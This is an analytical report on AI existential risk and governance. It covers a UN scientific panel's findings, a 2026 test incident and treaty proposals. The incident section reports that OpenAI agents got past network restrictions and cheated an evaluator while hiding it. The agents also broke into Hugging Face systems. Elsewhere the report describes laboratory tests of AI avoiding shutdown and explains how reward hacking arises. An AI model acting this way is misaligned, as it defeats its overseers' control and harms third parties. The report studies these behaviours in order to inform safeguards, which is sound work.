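A goal here is a result that a system's actions consistently work towards, and it doesn't require consciousness or malice. Suppose a system's goal is to get the highest possible score on a test. It scores nothing if someone switches it off, and it may score better with more computers. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any goal, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. A capable system might therefore endanger people by resisting shutdown and seizing resources,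 even if its goal had nothing to do with them.

To get the probability of the whole argument, we multiply the probabilities of its five steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. Someone who gives every step an 80% chance gets 33% for the conclusion, while someone who gives every step 50% gets 3%. Moderate disagreement about the steps can therefore produce a tenfold difference in the estimated probability of extinction, about as large as the gap between forecasters described earlier.

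### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The panel can summarise evidence but can't tell governments what to do. Its mandate also excludes military uses, so it can't assess autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command systems.

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The panel has members from all five of the UN's regional groups. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and no other country has more than one. Guterres said the panel would let every country discuss AI "on an equal footing", Euronews (2026) reported.

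The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, after three months of work. The panel (2026) describes the findings as a "broad consensus" and explains that no member has to endorse every point. Governments don't approve the report's wording, although they do approve the wording of the main summaries from the UN's climate panel.

The panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes" but gives no probability of extinction, so nobody can cite it as endorsing all five steps of the argument. The omission doesn't show that its members consider extinction impossible, because a group that needs broad agreement tends to leave out claims that some members strongly dispute.

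### What the panel found

The panel's strongest evidence is about AI's capabilities. In 2026 the best AI system scored 88% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. Advanced models also found many previously unknown security flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Using these models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Newer models have improved on several of these results.

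Much of the concern is about agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the trend lasts another two years, agents that can now do a job that takes a programmer one working day could do one that takes 64 days at the faster rate, or about 11 at the slower rate. The panel also found that AI systems remain unreliable, particularly on complex projects and in the physical world.

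The panel's evidence on unintended goals includes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show what a system can do rather than how often it would do it. Some systems can also recognise tests and may behave differently during them.

This makes a good test result less reassuring. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous systems without ever failing a safe one. A system that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 45% of them, and the chance rises to about 6%. The panel adds that the companies design most of the safety tests themselves, and that governments mainly see the results that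 companies share.

Developers are giving AI agents more freedom to act. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, argued against this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They warned that an agent free to write and run its own code could override human control, and preferred systems that leave people some control.

### Evidence that comes too late

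Governments need evidence before they restrict a technology, but by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments had time to strengthen a weak first treaty on ozone, but they may not have that chance with AI, because the clearest proof that people could permanently lose control of a system would be that it had already happened.

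Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Scientists can't give such a guarantee for most powerful technologies, so its absence is only weak evidence of danger. The evidence dilemma has a similar weakness, because people could use it to justify restricting almost anything. More usefully, the panel suggests getting evidence sooner through independent testing, incident reports and monitoring of systems after release.

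Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had described the same dilemma in February. Governments at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series of reports to which this one belongs. The two projects have much in common, but they differ in who set them up and what they cover:

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
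|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who took part | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | 40 members from all UN regions |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Benefits as well as risks, including health, jobs, languages and children's rights |
| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize |

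Bengio and colleagues judged in February that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant ways. The UN panel cites their report repeatedly, and Bengio helped lead both projects, so agreement between the two reports shouldn't count as two independent findings.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026 OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity problems. In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on what happened, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. With no human directing the individual steps, the agents got past network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging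 Face, whose researchers had warned about autonomous agents the year before.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often the ordinary versions would behave like this.

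In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel distinguishes such behaviour from an ordinary mistake. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, and a more competent system would make fewer such errors. But if a system consistently works towards the wrong goal, making it more competent can make the problem worse.

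Training can produce such goals by accident. Developers often train an agent by scoring its attempts and strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. This can strengthen reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Suppose an agent can solve 30% of its problems honestly. By cheating, it could get full marks on 90% of them, but a checker catches half of the cheating attempts and gives them zero. Cheating still scores 45% on average, so training favours it. Training also favours the kinds of cheating that the checker misses, so it can teach the agent to hide its cheating.

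In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel offers two explanations. The immediate one is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Better security would fix the first problem, but it might only contain the second until agents became more capable.

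The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. It also refuses to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Its members relied on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. On this evidence, the five steps have very different levels of support:

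| Step | What the evidence shows | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are capable enough | Expert-level results in mathematics and cybersecurity | AI will become capable enough to overpower humanity |
| They pursue unintended goals | Cheating and concealment during training and tests | They will have lasting goals that conflict with human survival |
| They can act in the world | Agents entered another company's systems without permission | They could control money, weapons or industry on a large scale |
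| People fail to stop them | Several safeguards failed before people halted the activity | Determined efforts to regain control would fail |
| The harm is irreversible | No example | The whole step |

### Other routes to catastrophe

AI could also cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what its user wants. A terrorist might use it to attack power grids or make a pathogen. The panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological attacks, but that the size of the danger is poorly understood. The trial with laboratory beginners described earlier found no clear effect. Misuse is especially hard to control when a company lets anyone download a model, because the company can't take it back and users can remove its safeguards. As with engineered pathogens, it is much easier to see how misuse could cause a global catastrophe than how it could kill everyone.

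Another danger is that AI could concentrate power. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A ruler who could replace them with obedient AI systems would have less to fear from a revolt. The panel warns that control of AI by a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and it reports that AI already helps governments watch whole populations. A permanent authoritarian world regime would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. But the claim that AI could make a regime permanent is speculative, because even a regime with perfect control over its people could fall through infighting among its leaders or defeat in a war.

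*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people might also lose influence gradually, without a coup. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did nearly all the work, they would have less reason to do so, even if every AI system followed its instructions. Each decision to replace a person might look sensible, but together the decisions could leave people unable to change course.

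The UN panel gives this danger little attention. It cites an economic scenario in which wages' share of output falls from about 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks, but says that nobody can yet draw a clear conclusion about AI's effect on employment. Ressa is more worried about AI-generated lies, which she calls an "information Armageddon" in an interview with UN News (2026). If voters can't tell what is true, they may lose control of their governments long before machines take their jobs. But a loss of influence is existential only if people can never regain it, and no evidence shows that the loss would be permanent.

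### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using extinction forecasts in policy, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that even if laboratories make fast progress, hospitals, factories and governments will need a long time to reorganise their work, especially where mistakes could kill people. The panel's economic findings partly support this argument. Factories got electricity decades before it clearly raised their productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them.

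Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on the access and authority people give it. People will normally want to see a system work reliably on small jobs first. One that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at those jobs long before anyone let it run a factory. They take deceptive behaviour seriously but treat it as an engineering problem. Companies can limit what a system may access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other software.

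The breach of Hugging Face gives each side some support. Ordinary security measures might well have prevented it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. However, the agents took access to Hugging Face's systems that nobody had decided to give them, so a policy of granting trust slowly would not have stopped them. The slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories also offers little protection against an accident inside an AI company, where people adopt new systems much faster. The panel says developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code.

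Much therefore depends on whether safeguards improve as quickly as the systems they contain. The Firefox repairs show that defenders can use the same capabilities as attackers. But defenders must find flaws first and then get everyone to install the repairs, while an attacker may need only one flaw that somebody missed.

### Can current methods reach superintelligence?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't teach a system enough about how the physical world works. If he is right, simply making today's models larger will not produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. The panel expects shortages of energy and good data to hamper progress too, so the length of tasks AI can complete may not keep doubling.

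These doubts are more about how and when superintelligence might arrive than whether it is possible. LeCun favours systems that learn how the world works by observing it, and the panel expects the field to move in that direction. That change could take decades or happen quickly. The best systems now score almost 100% on many benchmarks, so those benchmarks can't show how much better one system is than another, or how far either is from superintelligence.

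A system could also do great harm without being superintelligent. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while AI was still unreliable at many ordinary tasks. Many fast agents that were merely good at hacking could cause worldwide damage. Killing everyone or permanently taking control would be much harder, so LeCun's doubts weaken the argument that AI could cause extinction more than the argument that it could cause a global catastrophe.

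### From a contained incident to extinction

OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test, and people were able to stop them. They had no known plan to harm anyone, and they needed electricity and computers that people maintained. A system that killed everyone would soon stop working unless machines could already run power stations, make chips and repair one another. A system with a short-term goal might not try to avoid this, but it would still need a way to kill people all over the world, and the incident doesn't show that any AI system has one.

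Bengio and others reply that an incident like this matters because the same mechanisms could operate in more capable systems. Companies are also trying to build the robots and automated factories that would make AI less dependent on people. The incident is therefore a good reason to study and improve safeguards now, but it can't support an estimate of the chance of extinction, because a break-in by a test system is little evidence of whether a future system could defeat a worldwide effort to shut it down.

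Several members of the UN panel object to the way people talk about these risks. Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer has a commercial interest in calming fears about AI, but Ressa, who has no such interest, also complained that the debate jumps between killer robots and dismissal. Ressa herself used the word "Armageddon", which suggests how hard it is to avoid dramatic language. At the same event, Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

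New evidence could narrow that disagreement even if no disaster occurs. It would be far more alarming if agents kept running on outside computers after their developers tried to shut them down, or if the same harmful goal appeared across many unrelated tasks. If independent testers repeatedly searched hard for these behaviors and did not find them, even as systems became more capable, the case that AI could cause extinction would be weaker.

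## What governments have agreed about AI

No treaty limits how capable AI systems may be. Governments have so far agreed to discuss AI at the UN and to protect human rights from its misuse. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about accidents. The European Union has gone further, with a law that requires developers to look for catastrophic risks in their most capable models.

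### A UN forum that can't make rules

On 6 and 7 July 2026, more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus, in the same resolution that set up the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an essay on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, it is the first forum under an Assembly mandate in which every country can discuss how to govern AI. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

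The Dialogue's purpose is to discuss cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It has no power to adopt rules. Its chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, summarize the discussion, but the summary is not binding. The resolution covers only civilian AI, so the Dialogue has no mandate to deal with weapons.

Governments didn't agree on what the problem was. According to an essay on EJIL: Talk!, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries didn't mention human rights in their statements. Many speakers wanted some coordination of national rules, but they had few proposals for where governments would meet to stop AI from threatening peace or security. The most common request was for access to the technology, which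 is the subject most likely to produce real commitments, according to the essay.

### A treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United States, which signed under President Biden. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

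Countries that ratify the treaty must make sure their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions and consider banning uses that can't be made compatible with those principles. For private companies, governments can apply the treaty's rules or choose other measures with the same aim.

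The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments may exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes most research and development, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore spend years training a dangerous system before the treaty affected its work much. Members report their actions to one another, and each must have its own oversight body, but there are no international inspectors.

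The treaty has no provisions on extinction or loss of control. It could make it harder for a government to use AI to entrench itself in power, which is one route to permanent tyranny. However, a government planning to do this would be unlikely to join.

### European law with effects abroad

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers an AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That is about a month of work for 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

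Developers of these models must:

- test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office
- protect the models and the computers they run on from theft and attack.

A voluntary code published in 2025 explains how to comply. It names four risks that developers should examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Researchers think the first two are the main ways AI could kill very large numbers of people.

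Since August 2026 the Act has allowed the Commission to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, ordering a company to withdraw the model and imposing fines. The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The EU has influence over developers in California and China because losing access to its market of about 450 million customers would hurt most companies. The Montreal Protocol used market access in a similar way. But a company that stayed out of Europe could still build a system whose failure harmed people there, and the EU's AI Act exempts AI built only for military purposes.

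It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. This could be a serious gap, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. The compute threshold is only a rough guide to danger, since it is based on the amount of computation used in training, and a smaller model could be more dangerous than a larger one. However, the Commission can add models below the threshold to the list.

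### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which makes the Grok models) signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by the end of 2026 it would set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then the companies should also announce how they will monitor their models' alignment and keep them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". They committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by that date to review compliance.

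These controls address what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than the UN Dialogue or the Council of Europe's treaty, because they apply inside the company, where the agents were being tested when they broke out. Their weakness is that a company hires its own auditor and can replace one who finds too much. A company that breaks the Accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, whereas India risked losing its funding if it failed an audit while closing its CFC factories.

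### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China make most of the world's leading AI models, so an agreement between them could achieve more than a forum of 170 countries. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

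The Trump administration resumed the discussion after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept US limits on chip exports out of the talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called a dialogue that month the countries' first on AI, but this overlooks the earlier Geneva meeting.

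When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged Trump to keep AI under human control, but Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Even so, two days later both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Their militaries would also sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

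A channel between Washington and Beijing could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American computers and have to decide whether it was the start of a war. A quick call from Washington might persuade Beijing to wait. But a government that had launched a real attack would also call it an accident, so Beijing would want proof, such as the agents' activity logs. Washington might hesitate to share logs that revealed how its best systems worked.

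The September announcement didn't make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, also wanted to know who would be at each end of the line.

In mid-November the channel still wasn't working. VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, cited Reuters as reporting that senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly. This can work while the officials know and trust each other, but it is a poor substitute for a line staffed around the clock. Politics may also have slowed progress. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had made safety talks less likely.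 She said infighting in Washington left Beijing unsure whom to talk to.

### What Trump and Xi put in writing

Nine days before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

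China's written account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The White House had not published its own account when CNA reported on the summit.

American officials made the more specific claims afterwards. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry wrote about human control in general and didn't mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz.

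Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version might require a person to approve every strike, while under the second a commander could approve an operation once and let machines choose 500 targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

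The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump and Xi had also met Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

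The United States and China kept competing throughout. On the day Trump and Xi met, a new American rule took effect that was meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil.

The two presidents may meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The United States, as host, has cut the number of working groups from 16 to four and put deregulation at the centre of the programme, which treats AI mainly as a source of innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The official agenda is therefore unlikely to produce new limits on AI, and any progress on AI safety will probably come from private talks between Trump and Xi.

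### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Countries have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

Suppose each of the 128 members had just a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objected would be:

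0.99^128 ≈ 28%

The calculation is simplified, since real governments influence one another and some objections are much more likely than others. But it shows how hard it is to satisfy every country, even with a proposal that almost all of them like. On this subject, several of the countries with the most advanced weapons had strong reasons to object.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement on "killer robots" to begin by the end of 2026. Before a week-long conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them, but the proposal failed. On 21 November the conference members agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports. About 100 countries supported the plan, while the United States, Russia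 and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it less favourably. Campaigners were harsher, and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International accused governments of putting off the problem for another two years. The members did at least set a date, but the new mandate leaves the main obstacle in place, because Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

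The countries that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere. Governments did that with landmines after the same convention failed to ban them in 1996, and more than 160 countries joined the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several countries near Russia have recently left. A treaty like that can still change how armies behave, because many governments don't want the shame of using an outlawed weapon. It would offer much less protection against an AI system that only one or two countries could build.

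### The argument over global rules

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, a day before he announced joint guardrails with Xi. These positions are compatible if he rejects rules made by international bodies but accepts deals he negotiates himself. He regards AI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA, and argues that regulation would slow American companies and help China take the lead. Bessent says that staying ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

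This case has some historical support. The Soviet Union cheated on a biological weapons treaty, and a country that obeyed an AI treaty could similarly fall behind one that cheated. But an American lead would help only against foreign attackers, not if an American company lost control of its own system. A government determined to stay ahead would also be more reluctant to let its companies slow down.

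The United States has accepted some international commitments on AI. In November it signed a declaration with nine countries, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, on protecting the supply of chips and other technology. VOA reports that they promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling. These commitments protect the signatories' technology from rivals but don't require anyone to make it safer.

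China's government responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that it opposed closed, exclusive groups. Since 2023 it has argued that AI rules should be made through the UN and that every country should have an equal right to develop AI. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These proposals appeal to countries that have no say in American decisions. They would also suit China, because American export controls would be hard to defend in a forum where most members want better access to technology. China's 2023 proposal doesn't include international inspections, so other countries would have to rely on China's word that AI stayed under human control.

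Some leaders want more than either government has offered. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration at the UN on 21 September that AI must remain under human control. The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI development, and French President Emmanuel Macron and Finnish President Alexander Stubb pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomes the calls for control but complains that they lack practical solutions. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. The declaration can't slow the leading AI companies unless the countries that host them act.

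### How much of this bears on existential risk?

| Arrangement | Who is in it | What it requires | Who checks | What it covers on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing | Nobody | Discussion of safe AI, without military uses |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National bodies, with reports to other members | Nothing specific |
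| EU AI Act | 27 EU countries, and any company offering a model there | Testing, reducing risks, security and incident reports | The Commission, which can impose fines | Loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, among others |
| White House Accord | The US government and six companies | Voluntary internal controls | Auditors hired by the companies, and board committees | Monitoring of alignment and of unexpected access to computer systems |
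| US–China channel | The United States and China | Warnings about serious incidents, once it works | Nobody | Accidents that could start a conflict |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 countries | More work on a possible accord by 2028 | Nobody | Machines that kill without human control |

These arrangements mostly address the middle steps of the five-step argument that AI could become an existential risk. The EU Act and the White House Accord could help companies notice a misaligned system and limit what it can access. None of the six arrangements stops anyone from building a more capable system, and governments have not agreed at what point development should pause.

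The agreements on military AI are the weakest. The UN Dialogue, the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU Act all exclude it, which leaves only a spoken agreement between two presidents and talks that Russia or the United States can block. If the spoken agreement keeps people in charge of major attacks, it would lower the chance that a software error starts a war between nuclear powers. That would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, but it would do little about an AI system that nobody could switch off.

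AI governance in 2026 has some similarities to ozone governance in 1985, which could be grounds for optimism. In 1985, governments had only the Vienna Convention and were still two years away from real limits on CFCs. AI now has a scientific panel and a regular forum, and a serious incident has caught leaders' attention, much as the Antarctic ozone hole did. However, the United States, which has the leading AI companies, opposes global rules, whereas in 1985 it was already pressing other countries to limit CFCs despite being one of the largest producers.

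## Proposals for a treaty limiting advanced AI

Several researchers have drafted treaties that would limit how capable AI may become. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published one of the most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of that would justify a halt, perhaps for decades, but admit that governments don't yet have the political will for one.

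The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without other countries, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. The agreement would therefore eventually have to include nearly every country. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs.

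### How much training to allow

Nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore limits the computation that goes into training, which is easier to measure:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
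| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the proposed limit and one of the highest published figures for any model. Companies could keep running such models but couldn't train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation.

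Anyone could keep a small cluster of chips without registering it. The largest would have the power of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

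Matching Grok 4 on the same chips would take about 1,000 years. But someone with $500,000 and a downloaded model could use the cluster to pass the 10^23 limit on further training in 73 days, without using any chips that inspectors knew about. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight chips, but that would only extend the time to about five months.

### Are chips like uranium?

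Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them, including serial numbers. The country would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

Many of the writers Hatz reviews object that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material. A model is a file that people can copy, and chips give off no radiation. Scher and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by counting hardware instead of software. Mauricio Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, thinks that checking an AI agreement this way could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms control if governments develop the methods in advance.

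Tracking new chips is plausible because their supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Existing chips are harder to find. Intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, but they might miss one with 1,000, and one with fewer than 100 could be very difficult to find.

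A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 limit in about 12 days, but would still take 16 years to match Grok 4 with 2025 methods. Inspectors could therefore miss some chips without disaster, provided training methods stopped improving.

They would also have to know what the registered chips were doing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still letting people use chatbots. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Chips that securely report their own activity would make this much easier, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, or owners would have to switch the chips off.

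Watching this many sites would have a precedent. The IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. However, the comparison with uranium fails once a company has released a model for download, because anyone can then copy it for almost nothing, whereas every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

### Better algorithms and a ban on research

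Limits on computation get weaker as algorithms improve. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If *t* is the number of years until 10^24 FLOP buys what 5 × 10^26 buys now, then:

3^t = 500

t = ln 500 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years

In two and a half years, a single H100 chip could do what 16 do today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered nearly two years' worth of improvement at once.

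The draft therefore bans research into faster AI chips, better ways to train general-purpose AI, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Members would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

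Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced models. That is few enough to keep track of, but they also estimate that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and any of them might have a good idea at home on an ordinary computer. A 1946 US law that made nuclear weapons information secret by default is a partial precedent for restricting AI research. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates free speech. In the best-known case under the law, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case in 1979.

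Restricting research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea", is the weakest part of their plan. The computation limit would fail within years without research restrictions, but enforcing them would mean monitoring many people who have done nothing dangerous.

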